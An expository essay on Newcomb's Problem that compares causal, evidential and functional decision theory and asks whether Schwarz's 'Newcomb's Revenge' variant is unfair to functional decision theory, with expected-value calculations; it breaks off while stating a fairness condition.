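# Newcomb's Revenge and the question of whether it is unfair to functional decision theory

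## Newcomb's Problem and three theories of rational choice

Newcomb's Problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. An agent picks between two options after a predictor has forecast the choice and set the payoffs based on that forecast. William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore laboratory in California, devised the problem, and Robert Nozick introduced it in a 1969 essay to other philosophers, who have used it ever since to test theories of rational choice. The two established rivals are causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT). A newer theory, functional decision theory (FDT), is appealing partly because agents who follow it predictably get a million dollars in Newcomb's Problem.

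In a variant called Newcomb's Revenge, followers of FDT end up poorer than followers of CDT. Whether the variant is unfair to FDT depends on details of the original problem and on what an FDT agent works out when she decides.

### The two boxes

An agent stands in front of two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast her choice. The predictor put the million in the opaque box if it expected her to one-box and left the box empty if it expected her to two-box. The predictor is now gone, and the agent knows all of this.

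In Nozick's original version, both boxes were opaque. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, made the first one transparent for ease of exposition. The change doesn't affect the problem, since the agent knows about the $1,000 either way. Nozick also closed a loophole by specifying that the predictor leaves the second box empty if it expects the agent to decide by a random event, such as a coin toss.

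The choice and the forecast together give four possible outcomes.

| | Predictor expected one-boxing (opaque box full) | Predictor expected two-boxing (opaque box empty) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent one-boxes | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent two-boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The argument for taking both boxes starts from the fact that the money is already in the opaque box or it isn't, and nothing the agent does now will change that. If the box is full, two-boxing pays $1,001,000 against $1,000,000. If the box is empty, two-boxing pays $1,000 against nothing. She gains $1,000 in either case, so she should take both. Decision theorists call this a dominance argument, because one act dominates another if it is at least as good in every state of the world and better in some.

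The argument for one box starts from the predictor's record. Almost everyone who one-boxes finds the million and almost everyone who two-boxes finds an empty box, so the agent should expect about $1,000,000 from one act and about $1,000 from the other. How good must the predictor be for this to work? Suppose she is right with probability *p*, whichever act the agent chooses, and suppose each extra dollar is worth as much as the last. The expected values are then

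$$EV(\text{one box}) = 1{,}000{,}000\,p$$

$$EV(\text{two boxes}) = 1{,}000\,p + 1{,}001{,}000\,(1-p) = 1{,}001{,}000 - 1{,}000{,}000\,p$$

One-boxing comes out ahead when 2,000,000*p* exceeds 1,001,000, or when *p* exceeds 0.5005, so a predictor barely better than a coin toss is enough. The threshold is so low because the opaque prize is a thousand times the transparent one. If the opaque prize were only $2,000, *p* would have to exceed 0.75.

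Readers of *Scientific American* mostly found the second argument more convincing. Gardner, in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, a 1974 column, printed Nozick's comments on the letters that an earlier column had drawn. Of the first 148 writers, 89 would take one box and 37 would take both. The remaining 22 suggested some form of cheating or rejected the set-up as impossible. Many one-boxers wrote that the dominance argument defeats itself, because the predictor will have foreseen anyone who accepts it. Nozick thought this reply too easy. A convinced two-boxer fully expects to walk away with $1,000 and still thinks that taking both boxes is right, since leaving the $1,000 behind would not have put a million in the other box. (Whether the one-boxers' predictable wealth refutes her is the subject of the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument, a dispute in its own right.)

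Professional philosophers lean slightly the other way. According to PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, 39.03% of the 1,071 philosophers who answered the question in the 2020 PhilPapers Survey accepted or leaned toward two boxes, 31.19% accepted or leaned toward one, and 30.81% gave some other answer. The 48 decision theorists who answered were far less divided, with 73% favouring two boxes and 21% one.

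### Good news and good effects

Each argument rests on a general principle about how to choose, and Nozick tried to separate the principles with a case that involves no predictor. A man knows that his father was either S or T. S carried a gene that kills people in their middle thirties and also gives them a tendency toward scholarly pursuits, and T did not. The man must decide between graduate school and professional baseball, and he would be somewhat happier as an academic, whether or not he dies young. Choosing graduate school may be evidence that S was his father, but it cannot change who his father was. According to Gardner's column, Nozick called it "perfectly wild" to reason from that evidence to choosing baseball.

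Nozick concluded that the dominance argument can be set aside only if the act influences the state, and that a statistical link between them is not enough. He was cautious about extending this conclusion from the easy case to Newcomb's Problem, and insisted that anyone who argues from a parallel example must also explain why Newcomb's Problem feels so much less clear. But his distinction between influence and a statistical link divides the two established theories.

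EDT is the theory that an agent should choose the act that would be the best news, given everything the act indicates about the world. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, write it as

$$\mathrm{EDT}(P,x)=\underset{a\in A}{\operatorname{argmax}}\;\mathbb{E}\,(V\mid \mathrm{Obs}=x,\ \mathrm{Act}=a)$$

Here *P* stands for the agent's probabilities, *x* for what she has observed, *A* for the acts open to her and *V* for the value of the outcome. The symbol 𝔼 stands for an expected value, "argmax" for the act that makes it highest, and the vertical bar for "given that". For each act, the agent supposes she has learned that she will do it, updates all her beliefs in the ordinary way, and calculates the value she can expect.

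If the predictor is right 99% of the time, a follower of EDT who supposes that she one-boxes gives the opaque box a 0.99 probability of being full, so her expected value is $990,000. (The paper mistakenly prints $999,000.) If she supposes that she two-boxes, the probability falls to 0.01 and the expected value is $11,000. She therefore one-boxes, as she would for any predictor accuracy *p* above 0.5005.

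Her verdict depends on her not being certain in advance what she will do. If she is certain that she will two-box, one-boxing has probability zero for her, and she cannot update on an event of probability zero. One-boxing is then left out of the comparison, and she two-boxes.

CDT is the theory that an agent should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. The formula needs one more ingredient, a graph *G* whose arrows show what causes what:

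$$\mathrm{CDT}(P,G,x)=\underset{a\in A}{\operatorname{argmax}}\;\mathbb{E}\,(V\mid do(\mathrm{Act}=a),\ \mathrm{Obs}=x)$$

The *do* operator comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. To apply it, the agent sets the variable for her act to some value, then follows the arrows from it and recalculates the probabilities of the variables they lead to. Everything else, including the causes of the act, keeps the probability it had before. This calculation shows what would happen if someone intervened to change the act, rather than what one would infer from learning about it.

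In Newcomb's Problem no arrow runs from the act to the opaque box, because the predictor has already decided whether to fill it. Let *q* be the agent's probability that the box is full. Setting her act to either option leaves *q* unchanged, so the expected value is 1,000,000*q* for one-boxing and 1,001,000*q* + 1,000(1 − *q*), or 1,000,000*q* + 1,000, for two-boxing. Two-boxing is therefore better by exactly $1,000 whatever *q* is, and the predictor's accuracy doesn't enter the calculation. This is the dominance argument. An agent who follows CDT can work out that she will two-box, and so can the predictor, so the agent should expect to find the opaque box empty.

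### Functional decision theory

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed FDT at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research non-profit. They wanted a rule whose followers would take only one box in Newcomb's Problem but would not reason like Nozick's baseball player.

Yudkowsky and Soares start from the idea that a decision is the result of a procedure, and that more than one physical system can carry out the same procedure. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the world will both show 7336 when someone enters 6288 + 1048. Their displays match because both compute the same function on the same input, although neither display causes the other. Yudkowsky and Soares call this link subjunctive dependence. When two systems compute the same function, the behaviour of each subjunctively depends on that function. A coincidence does not count as subjunctive dependence. If a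 calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, the one in Tokyo would still have been pink had the one in Paris been green. Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. For example, a scribe who writes down what the Paris calculator displays would have written something else had the display been different.

They argue that an accurate predictor is like the second calculator. She builds a representation of the agent, which might be a mental model, notes or a simulation, and bases her forecast on what the representation does. If the representation is good, the forecast and the act are two results of the same decision function. An imperfect representation weakens this link but doesn't remove it, just as one can still infer a good deal from a calculator that occasionally malfunctions.

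FDT is then the theory that an agent should choose the output of her decision function that gives the best result wherever that function is computed. In symbols:

$$\mathrm{FDT}(P,G,x)=\underset{a\in A}{\operatorname{argmax}}\;\mathbb{E}\,\bigl(V\mid do(\mathrm{FDT}(\underline{P},\underline{G},\underline{x})=a)\bigr)$$

The graph *G* now shows logical as well as causal dependence. The expression with underlined letters names a variable in the agent's model of the world, whose value is the output of the FDT procedure on exactly those inputs. A follower of CDT intervenes on her physical act, while a follower of FDT intervenes one step further back, on the function's output, and updates everything that depends on it.

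In the FDT agent's graph of Newcomb's Problem, arrows run from the output of her decision function to both her act and the prediction. When she sets the output to "one-box", she imagines both taking one box and the predictor having forecast it, so the opaque box is full with probability 0.99 and the expected value is $990,000. When she sets it to "two-box", the act and the forecast both change, the probability drops to 0.01, and the expected value is $11,000, so she one-boxes. EDT gives the same figures, but she reaches them through a claim about what depends on her decision function, while a follower of EDT needs only a correlation between the act and the prediction.

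Yudkowsky and Soares argue that she doesn't have the option of going through this reasoning, becoming nearly sure that the million is there, and then taking both boxes. She would take both only if her decision function yielded "two-box", and in that case the predictor's model would yield the same and the box would probably be empty. So she never compares a full box plus $1,000 with a full box alone.

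This answer raises a difficulty for FDT, because an agent weighing two-boxing must imagine a mathematical fact being different. If a function yields "one-box" on a given input, it does so of logical necessity, just as 6288 + 1048 equals 7336. Philosophers call a conditional that starts from an impossibility a counterpossible, and they have no agreed account of how to reason with one. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that this is FDT's main drawback relative to CDT. Their formula works given a graph of the logical dependencies, but they have no general method for discovering such a graph from observation, and they call this perhaps the largest open problem for the theory. They regard the difficulty as technical and point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow from conjectures that may turn out to be false. That is a fair point, but it doesn't supply the missing method.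 FDT gives a clear verdict in Newcomb's Problem because the description of the case supplies the graph. When a description leaves the dependencies open, two people could apply the same formula and disagree.

The three theories give different results only in unusual circumstances. If an agent's act correlates only with its effects, all three formulas assign the same value to each act. The values can differ when something else, such as a forecast, correlates with the act without being caused by it.

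FDT has hardly any following among academic decision theorists. The PhilPapers question doesn't measure support for it, because respondents chose between one box and two, not between theories, and a philosopher who takes one box may well do so on evidential grounds. Related ideas do have a history in academic philosophy, and Yudkowsky and Soares name David Gauthier, Wolfgang Spohn and Christopher Meacham among their forerunners. But enthusiasm for FDT itself is concentrated in online communities outside the universities. One academic who had co-written a paper arguing for FDT later disclosed private reservations in an online discussion, to keep the count of academics who like the theory accurate. The same academic was surprised at how many people there thought the theory was mature.

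### A predictor who reads a gene

FDT's verdict depends on how the predictor makes her forecast, not just on how often she is right. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with the smoking lesion, a standard case in which a lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and escaping the cancer is worth $1,000,000, matching the stakes in Newcomb's Problem. A follower of EDT, on the usual reading, refrains from smoking because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. (Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey worked out versions of EDT whose followers smoke, but those followers also two-box.) A follower of FDT smokes. The lesion contains no model of the agent's reasoning, so when she imagines her decision function yielding a different output, the lesion stays the same.

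The same reasoning applies to a predictor who uses a blood test instead of studying how agents think. She puts the million in the opaque box if the agent carries a certain gene. In the past, 99% of one-boxers have carried it and 99% of two-boxers have lacked it, so her record matches the original predictor's. A follower of EDT calculates the same expected values as before, $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, and one-boxes. A follower of CDT still two-boxes, and this time a follower of FDT does too. Let *g* be the FDT follower's probability that she carries the gene. No arrow runs from her decision function to her genes, so *g* is the same in both of her imagined scenarios. One-boxing is worth 1,000,000*g* and two-boxing is worth 1,000,000*g* + 1,000, so she takes both boxes.

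We can check that the difference is real by asking which commitments a follower of CDT would make in advance. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine offering her two chances to bind herself to a later act, so that she has nothing left to decide when the time comes. She would bind herself to one-box before Newcomb's predictor makes the forecast, because doing so causes the predictor to expect one-boxing. She would refuse to bind herself never to smoke, because that would not affect the lesion. By the same test, she would refuse to bind herself to one-box for the gene-reader, because her blood test would come out the same either way.

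The line between modelling a decision and reading a correlate of it is not always clear. In one of Nozick's versions, the predictor is a graduate student from another planet who measures the state of people's brains. If the student uses the measurements to reconstruct how a person will reason about the boxes, the forecast depends subjunctively on that person's decision function, and a follower of FDT one-boxes. If the student instead looks up some neural trait in a table of past choices, a follower of FDT two-boxes. Followers of EDT and CDT need not know which method the student uses, but a follower of FDT cannot decide without a view on it.

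### One function, separate outputs

In the FDT formula, the agent intervenes on a variable that stands for the output of the decision function given a particular model of the situation and particular observations. The variable does not stand for her general character or her allegiance to a theory, and this matters a great deal for the cases that philosophers have since built against FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares use this detail to contrast FDT with CDT. When a follower of CDT observes something new, she updates her probabilities and intervenes on the same variable as before, her act, whereas a follower of FDT intervenes on a different variable.

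The calculator shows why. The same machine gives 7336 for 6288 + 1048 and 7337 for 6288 + 1049, but we can imagine the first result being different without imagining anything about the second. Likewise, if *N* is an agent's model of Newcomb's Problem and *R* is her model of some other problem, then FDT(*N*), which is "one-box", and FDT(*R*) are separate values. When she faces *R*, she asks what would happen if FDT(*R*) were different, and she holds FDT(*N*) fixed along with the rest of the background.

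Suppose that the predictor in *R* pays people according to what they would do in *N*. The predictor may have a perfect model of the agent's decision function, and the payment may depend subjunctively on one of that function's outputs, but that output is FDT(*N*), and the agent in *R* is choosing FDT(*R*). She has no more control over the payment than over a gene or a lesion, so FDT gives her no reason to act differently in *R* to get it.

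Yudkowsky and Soares explicitly say that an agent who follows functional decision theory asks what would happen if her decision procedure reached a different conclusion, not what would happen if she used a different procedure.

The separation is clearest when the agent's model covers a single problem. In the version of FDT that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer, the agent chooses a policy, a rule that assigns an act to every observation she might make. They say that choosing a policy instead of an act makes no difference to the cases in their paper, but it could matter for an agent who thinks she may face both *N* and *R*. If her model contains both problems, and she tells them apart only by what she observes, a single policy covers both, and what she would do in *N* is part of what she is choosing.

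## Newcomb's Revenge: a predictor that pays two-boxers

In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* (2022), Wolfgang Schwarz objected to FDT with the case of a predictor who pays people according to what they would do in a different problem from the one they face. Schwarz is an academic decision theorist who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper.

He came to the case through his undergraduates. Some of them were one-boxers, but few of those reasoned like followers of EDT. The rest thought that committing to one-boxing would make the predictor likely to put a million in the box. Many of the one-boxers agreed that this argument also supported one-boxing when both boxes are transparent. EDT recommends two-boxing in that version, because the agent can already see what is in the boxes and her act gives her no further news about it.

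### Binding before the forecast

The students' reason is most convincing if the agent hears about the problem before the predictor makes the forecast. Even a follower of CDT would then commit herself to one-boxing, and if the predictor is right 99% of the time, that commitment raises her expected winnings by $979,000.

Schwarz takes the term "binding" from a 2004 paper by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, who found that binding helps with several puzzles about infinity. It would also help agents who can be led into a sure loss by a sequence of choices, and players who do badly in games because nobody believes their threats or assurances. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne concluded that an ideally rational agent needs a capacity for binding. Christopher Meacham compared this to saying that such an agent needs a capacity for randomising, which he thinks is clearly false. Schwarz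 has defended the claim about randomising and has some sympathy for the one about binding.

He concludes that a rational agent might end up one-boxing but could not rationally decide to one-box. In his view, her rational decision was to bind herself beforehand. When she faces the boxes, she chooses nothing and carries out her earlier plan like an automaton. Followers of FDT disagree, since they one-box after deliberating on the spot.

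### Binding just in case

In the standard problem, the agent learns about the forecast only after the predictor has made it. Binding herself before the forecast would have helped, but she had no idea then that she would ever meet a predictor. According to Schwarz, the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn thinks we should all bind ourselves now, in case we meet one.

Schwarz then generalises the proposal to every problem. An agent could make a practice of choosing whatever the agents who do well in a problem are disposed to choose, and she could deliberate about which choice that is rather than choose blindly. Schwarz thinks this idea leads to a family of theories that includes FDT, Justin Fisher's disposition-based decision theory and Meacham's cohesive expected utility theory. The description fits FDT only loosely, since a follower of FDT takes both boxes when the predictor reads a gene, even though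 it is mostly the one-boxers who end up rich.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, offers a sweeping version of the proposal, inviting readers to make a "great commitment" to do, from now on, whatever it would have been good to have precommitted to. It calls this commitment tautologically good and says that anyone who makes it has, for all practical purposes, become an FDT agent.

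The argument for binding yourself to one-box, in case you ever face Newcomb's Problem, compares two people who differ only in what they would do in that problem. If they face it, the one-boxer will very probably end up richer. In every other situation they act alike, so they should do equally well. It therefore seems better to be the one-boxer.

Schwarz rejects the claim that one-boxers and two-boxers do equally well outside Newcomb's Problem. They can act alike and still fare differently if someone detects how each would act in that problem and treats them accordingly.

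### The payoffs

In Newcomb's Revenge, the agent again has a transparent box with $1,000 in it and an opaque box, and she may take the opaque box or both. A predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that she would two-box in Newcomb's Problem, and left the box empty if it predicted that she would one-box there.

| | Predictor expected one-boxing in Newcomb's Problem (opaque box empty) | Predictor expected two-boxing in Newcomb's Problem (opaque box full) |
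|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box now | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Agent takes both boxes now | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more in each column. In Newcomb's Problem, the predictor's record is a reason to take only one box, but that reason is absent here because the predictor was not forecasting the present choice. All three theories recommend taking both boxes.

A follower of CDT two-boxes because she can't change what is in the box, and a follower of FDT two-boxes because she treats what she would do in Newcomb's Problem as fixed. If a follower of EDT knows how she would choose in Newcomb's Problem, she learns nothing about the box from her present choice, so she takes the extra $1,000. If she is unsure, taking both boxes now may be evidence that she would also take both in Newcomb's Problem, which is what the predictor pays for.

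So everyone takes both boxes, and if the predictor is accurate, people who two-box in Newcomb's Problem leave with $1,001,000 and those who one-box in it leave with $1,000. In April 2023, a reader asked Schwarz whether a follower of FDT would want to bind herself to one-box in Newcomb's Problem and two-box in Newcomb's Revenge. Schwarz replied that December that of course everyone would take both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge. His point was about how much money people committed to one-boxing or two-boxing in Newcomb's Problem would find there.

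A one-boxer who leaves with $1,000 has therefore not made a mistake in Newcomb's Revenge, because her only alternative was to leave with nothing. She missed out on the million because of her disposition to one-box, which may never affect anything she does.

The predictor considers only what people would do in Newcomb's Problem and ignores their reasons. Followers of EDT therefore lose the million just as followers of FDT do, and so does someone who one-boxes out of superstition. Followers of Eells's and Jeffrey's versions of EDT would two-box in Newcomb's Problem, so they get the million, as followers of CDT do.

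For FDT, the result also depends on how the predictor in the imagined Newcomb's Problem predicts choices. If that predictor studies how people reason, a follower of FDT would one-box there, and she gets $1,000 in Newcomb's Revenge. If it reads a gene, she would two-box there, and she gets $1,001,000 in Newcomb's Revenge while a follower of EDT gets $1,000. Schwarz's objection works only if the imagined predictor studies reasoning.

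### When the forecast is about the present choice

Newcomb's Revenge is easy to confuse with a simpler problem, in which the predictor fills the opaque box if it expects the agent to two-box *in that same problem*. This version does no harm to FDT. Suppose the predictor models the agent's reasoning and is right with probability *p*. The follower of FDT then calculates

$$EV(\text{one box}) = 1{,}000{,}000\,(1-p)$$

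$$EV(\text{two boxes}) = 1{,}000{,}000\,p + 1{,}000$$

For *p* = 0.99, the expected values are $10,000 for one-boxing and $991,000 for two-boxing. A follower of FDT therefore takes both boxes and, if the predictor is right, leaves with $1,001,000. Followers of CDT and EDT do the same. The follower of FDT has no general preference for taking one box, and she takes both whenever being the kind of agent who two-boxes in *this* problem gets the box filled.

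The predictor can make a one-boxer lose only by forecasting a choice that she isn't facing. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a post on the Alignment Forum, contrasts a "straight" predictor, who knows what will happen, with a "counterfactual" predictor, who knows what someone would have done in a scenario that may not be real. Newcomb's Problem has a straight predictor, and Newcomb's Revenge has a counterfactual one.

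This difference makes the predictor's accuracy harder to check. In Newcomb's Problem, the agent's choice shows whether the forecast was right, so the predictor can build a public record. In Newcomb's Revenge, nobody sees the choice that the predictor forecast. To test the forecast, someone would have to put the same person in Newcomb's Problem as well and make sure that the first experience hadn't changed her mind. A thought experiment can stipulate that the predictor is accurate, so this doesn't make the case incoherent, but an agent in Newcomb's Revenge would need some other reason to believe that the predictor is accurate.

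### Is one case less fair than the other?

Schwarz expected supporters of FDT to complain that his case is unfair. He replied that he couldn't see why it should be more unfair than Newcomb's Problem, since the two cases looked "completely analogous" to him. The predictor favours people disposed to one-box in Newcomb's Problem and people disposed to two-box in Newcomb's Revenge, in each case by effectively giving them a million.

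In both Newcomb's Problem and Newcomb's Revenge, the predictor detects how a person would act in Newcomb's Problem and awards the million on that basis before she touches a box. A one-boxer in Newcomb's Problem must then act on her disposition, which costs her $1,000, whereas a two-boxer in Newcomb's Revenge collects the million without facing Newcomb's Problem. Whether this difference bears on fairness depends on how one defines a fair problem.

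In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog gives a simpler version of the case that involves no meaningful choice. A predictor offers someone a single box, which holds a million dollars if she would two-box in Newcomb's Problem and nothing if she would one-box. He grants that such examples may seem unfair but replies that Newcomb's Problem is unfair "in precisely this way", because it also makes the money in a box depend on someone's judgments in a decision problem.

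Removing the second box makes the objection easier to grasp, because nobody can wonder whether the one-boxer should have chosen differently, but it also lets a defender of FDT reply that a scenario without a choice can't test a theory of choice. Bentham's Bulldog compares the case to an imaginary law under which a government tortures everyone who thinks FDT is right. The law is the weaker example because it would single out people for believing a theory, while the predictor would pay anyone who would two-box, including someone who had never heard of decision theory.

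### The Inverse Newcomb's Problem

Geropy, a user of the forum LessWrong, described a predictor of this kind before Schwarz did. Geropy's post of 2 May 2019, *Functional Decision Theory vs Causal Decision Theory*, contains an "Inverse Newcomb's Problem" with the same boxes as Schwarz's case and the same rule for filling them. The predictor there has been right 99% of the time. Geropy was responding to Yudkowsky and Soares's remark that Newcomb's Problem punishes two-boxers and not rational agents. Geropy argued that the inverse problem would then punish one-boxers, and that a fair comparison should put each agent through both problems and add up the money.

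| | Newcomb's Problem | Inverse problem | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxer (follower of FDT) | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Two-boxer (follower of CDT) | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,002,000 |

Each agent gets the million in one of the two problems. Both take the transparent $1,000 in the inverse problem, but only the two-boxer also takes it in Newcomb's Problem, so she ends up with $1,000 more.

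The table ignores the predictor's errors, but they don't change the expected totals if the predictor is right with the same probability *p* in both problems, because they lower an agent's expected payoff in one problem by as much as they raise it in the other. A one-boxer expects 1,000,000*p* from the first and 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − *p*) from the second, which add up to $1,001,000 for any *p*. A two-boxer's expected total is likewise always $1,002,000.

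Readers on LessWrong objected to the comparison on several grounds. One commenter said that the inverse problem amounts to a predictor scanning someone's brain, giving them $1,001,000 or $1,000, and flying off. Geropy agreed and said that "scenario" would have been a better word than "problem", but maintained that Newcomb's Problem is much the same, because there the predictor scans someone's brain and gives them either at least $1,000,000 or at most $1,000.

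Another commenter thought this symmetry was fake, because Newcomb's Problem can be described completely without mentioning any other problem, while the inverse problem has to refer to Newcomb's Problem. Predictors who reward hypothetical acts in some other problem are also easy to invent. The commenter's example fills the opaque box for people who would *one-box* in Newcomb's Problem. Everyone takes both boxes in this case too, so one-boxers leave with $1,001,000 and two-boxers leave with $1,000. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a reply to Bentham's Bulldog, contains the same case, which it calls Newcomb's Apology, and also argues that Newcomb's Revenge works only if the predictor deceives the agent it simulates.

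Adding it to the list reverses the ranking. Over all three problems, one-boxers total $2,002,000 and two-boxers total $1,003,000. Geropy's two-boxers had the higher total because Geropy counted two problems, each once.

Geropy defended the equal weights by saying that everything depends on the predictor's motives, and that nobody could justify calling one motive more likely than the other. But having no reason to think one case more likely isn't a reason to think they are equally likely. Schwarz was more careful, saying that neither case is more far-fetched and that we can't say which disposition would do better without more information about the world.

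### How common must Newcomb's Problem be?

We can work out how much information we would need. Suppose an agent meets only these two problems, and a share *w* of her encounters are Newcomb's Problem while the rest are Newcomb's Revenge. If the predictors never err, her average winnings per encounter are

$$\text{One-boxer: } 1{,}000{,}000\,w + 1{,}000\,(1-w) = 1{,}000 + 999{,}000\,w$$

$$\text{Two-boxer: } 1{,}000\,w + 1{,}001{,}000\,(1-w) = 1{,}001{,}000 - 1{,}000{,}000\,w$$

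The one-boxer does better when

$$w > \frac{1{,}000{,}000}{1{,}999{,}000} \approx 0.50025$$

If Newcomb's Problem makes up even slightly more than half of the encounters, one-boxers earn more on average. If the split is exactly even, two-boxers earn an average of $500 more per encounter, which is Geropy's $1,000 spread over two problems.

Now suppose that the predictors are right 90% of the time in both problems. A one-boxer expects $900,000 from Newcomb's Problem and $101,000 from Newcomb's Revenge. A two-boxer expects $101,000 and $901,000. The one-boxer therefore gains $799,000 from her disposition in each Newcomb's Problem and loses $800,000 in each Newcomb's Revenge, so she does better overall when

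$$w > \frac{800{,}000}{1{,}599{,}000} \approx 0.5003$$

For any accuracy *p* above 0.5005, shared by both predictors, the break-even share is

$$w^{*} = \frac{1{,}000{,}000\,(2p-1)}{2{,}000{,}000\,(2p-1) - 1{,}000}$$

It stays close to one half unless the predictors are hardly better than a coin toss. At *p* = 0.51 it is about 0.513. At *p* = 0.5005 it reaches 1, because one-boxers then have no advantage even in Newcomb's Problem.

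The break-even share is close to one half only because the two predictors are equally accurate and pay the same prize. A counterfactual forecast might well be harder to get right. If the predictor in Newcomb's Problem is right 90% of the time and the predictor in Newcomb's Revenge only 80%, one-boxers lose $600,000 each time they face Newcomb's Revenge instead of $800,000, and the break-even share drops to about 0.43.

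Whether one-boxers do better overall depends on how much money is at stake in each problem, as well as how often each predictor turns up. Bentham's Bulldog describes Newcomb's Problem with $2,000 in the opaque box, so one-boxers gain at most $1,000 more than two-boxers. His single-box predictor pays two-boxers $1 million. In a world with only those two problems and accurate predictors, one-boxers would do better only if more than 99.9% of encounters were Newcomb's Problem.

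### What becomes of binding in advance

The calculation refutes the claim that one-boxers do better whatever the world is like. In a world where *w* is 0.4 and the predictors never err, the average one-boxer gets $400,600 per encounter and the average two-boxer gets $601,000. The claim was attractive because it seemed to let us recommend a disposition without knowing anything about the predictors. Greene (2018) had already made a related point about EDT in *Success-First Decision Theories*. EDT's followers tend to end up far richer in Newcomb problems, but he argues that this doesn't vindicate the theory, because their success does not generalise.

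One-boxers still do better in worlds where Newcomb's Problem is common enough, or lucrative enough, to outweigh Newcomb's Revenge. Many defenders of FDT may need only this weaker claim. The first reader to comment on Schwarz's post argued that situations resembling Newcomb's Problem occur all the time in everyday cooperation and that predictors like the one in Newcomb's Revenge are rare. If that is right, *w* is close to 1 and one-boxers do much better. Newcomb's Revenge provides no evidence about *w*, so it doesn't show that two-boxers do better in the actual world.

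The argument for binding oneself to one-box also largely holds when an agent knows that a prediction in Newcomb's Problem is coming. She knows which kind of predictor she will meet, which is information the just-in-case argument lacked. She would hesitate only if she also expected to meet a predictor that pays two-boxers, and if binding herself for one occasion would affect that predictor's prediction.

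Followers of CDT can accept all of this. Before any prediction, a follower of CDT would bind herself to one-box if she expected mostly Newcomb's Problems, but not if she expected mostly Newcomb's Revenges. Either way, she would be acting on the causal effects of binding, and she would not have to agree that one-boxing is rational once the predictor has gone.

The great commitment is harder to assess, because *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* leaves the exact meaning of "good to have precommitted to" to be settled later, and the phrase can be read in two ways. If it means good by the agent's expectations before any forecast, the commitment is hard to object to, but it doesn't require her to one-box in Newcomb's Problem until she has some estimate of *w* and of the stakes, so it depends on a guess about which predictors exist. If it means good in view of the problem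 she is now in, an agent in Newcomb's Problem always one-boxes. But in a world with enough Newcomb's Revenges, people who follow that rule will be poorer than people who never made the commitment, so the commitment is no longer tautologically good.

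## Predictors that reward a theory, and what makes a problem fair

Whether Newcomb's Revenge is unfair to FDT depends on what makes a problem fair. Almost everyone would call a problem unfair if it rewarded people just for holding a particular theory. *The Dick Kick'em Paradox*, a post on LessWrong, describes a mind reader who leaves you alone if you believe in one decision theory, ADT, and kicks you if you believe in another, BDT. Believers in ADT do better, but this doesn't show that ADT is the better theory, because the initials stand for any two theories that sometimes disagree, and another mind reader could just as well kick believers in ADT.

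*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* has a version with money, in which one character gives a million dollars to anyone who uses CDT and another gives the same amount to anyone who uses FDT. The people in cases like these have nothing to decide. The cases also can't show which theory is better, because anyone who accepts one as evidence has to accept the opposite case too.

### Does Newcomb's predictor reward a belief?

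*The Dick Kick'em Paradox* goes further and treats Newcomb's Problem as the same thing with a small game added to make it look like decision theory. The poster defended this in the comments by arguing that Newcomb's predictor fills the box before anyone acts, and causes come before their effects, so the predictor must be responding to what people believe and not to what they do.

Other commenters replied that the predictor's payout doesn't depend on anyone's reasons for choosing. Someone who hates touching transparent boxes, or who feels she doesn't deserve a guaranteed payout, gets the million just as a follower of FDT does. One commenter compared a man who makes death threats with a man who hands out brochures criticising the government. Both have only expressed themselves, but the police have a good reason to arrest the man making threats, because his words indicate what he will do. People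 can respond to a future act by using present evidence of it, without any effect coming before its cause.

The poster then revised the case so that the mind reader spares anyone who believes in a theory that recommends one-boxing in Newcomb's Problem and kicks everyone else. The poster took this to be exactly the criterion that Newcomb's predictor uses, but the two differ slightly. Newcomb's predictor would give a million to a convinced follower of CDT who one-boxes out of superstition, while this mind reader would kick them.

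The poster also described the criterion as what someone would do in a Newcomb-type scenario. That version handles the superstitious one-boxer, but the mind reader then stops judging theories and instead rewards people for what they would do in a problem they aren't facing, as the predictor in Newcomb's Apology does.

### Decision-determined problems

In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) tried to state how Newcomb's predictor differs from one that punishes agents for how they decide. Timeless decision theory (TDT) is a forerunner of FDT, and its followers also one-box. He argued against CDT partly because its followers, anticipating Newcomb's Problem, would wish they decided differently. But in some situations anyone would wish that. In his Alphabetical Box dilemma, a superintelligence offers you $1,000 in box A or $2,000 in box B, and will kill your daughter unless you choose by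 alphabetical order. It monitors your thoughts, so choosing A to save her doesn't count. An agent who weighs consequences would be better off as one who alphabetises, but this is no criticism of weighing consequences.

Yudkowsky therefore needed to restrict the dilemmas that count. He calls a dilemma fair if an agent's doing worse than others in it reflects badly on her rationality. This explains what the word is for, but it can't settle a dispute between people who disagree about rationality. So he adds a condition on the structure of the problem, which he calls decision-determination: all agents who make the same decision receive the same payoff, whatever algorithm produced the decision. If *C*(*a*) is the choice that agent *a* makes and *U*(*a*) is her payoff, or her expected payoff where chance is involved, the condition is

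$$C(a)=C(b)\ \Rightarrow\ U(a)=U(b)$$

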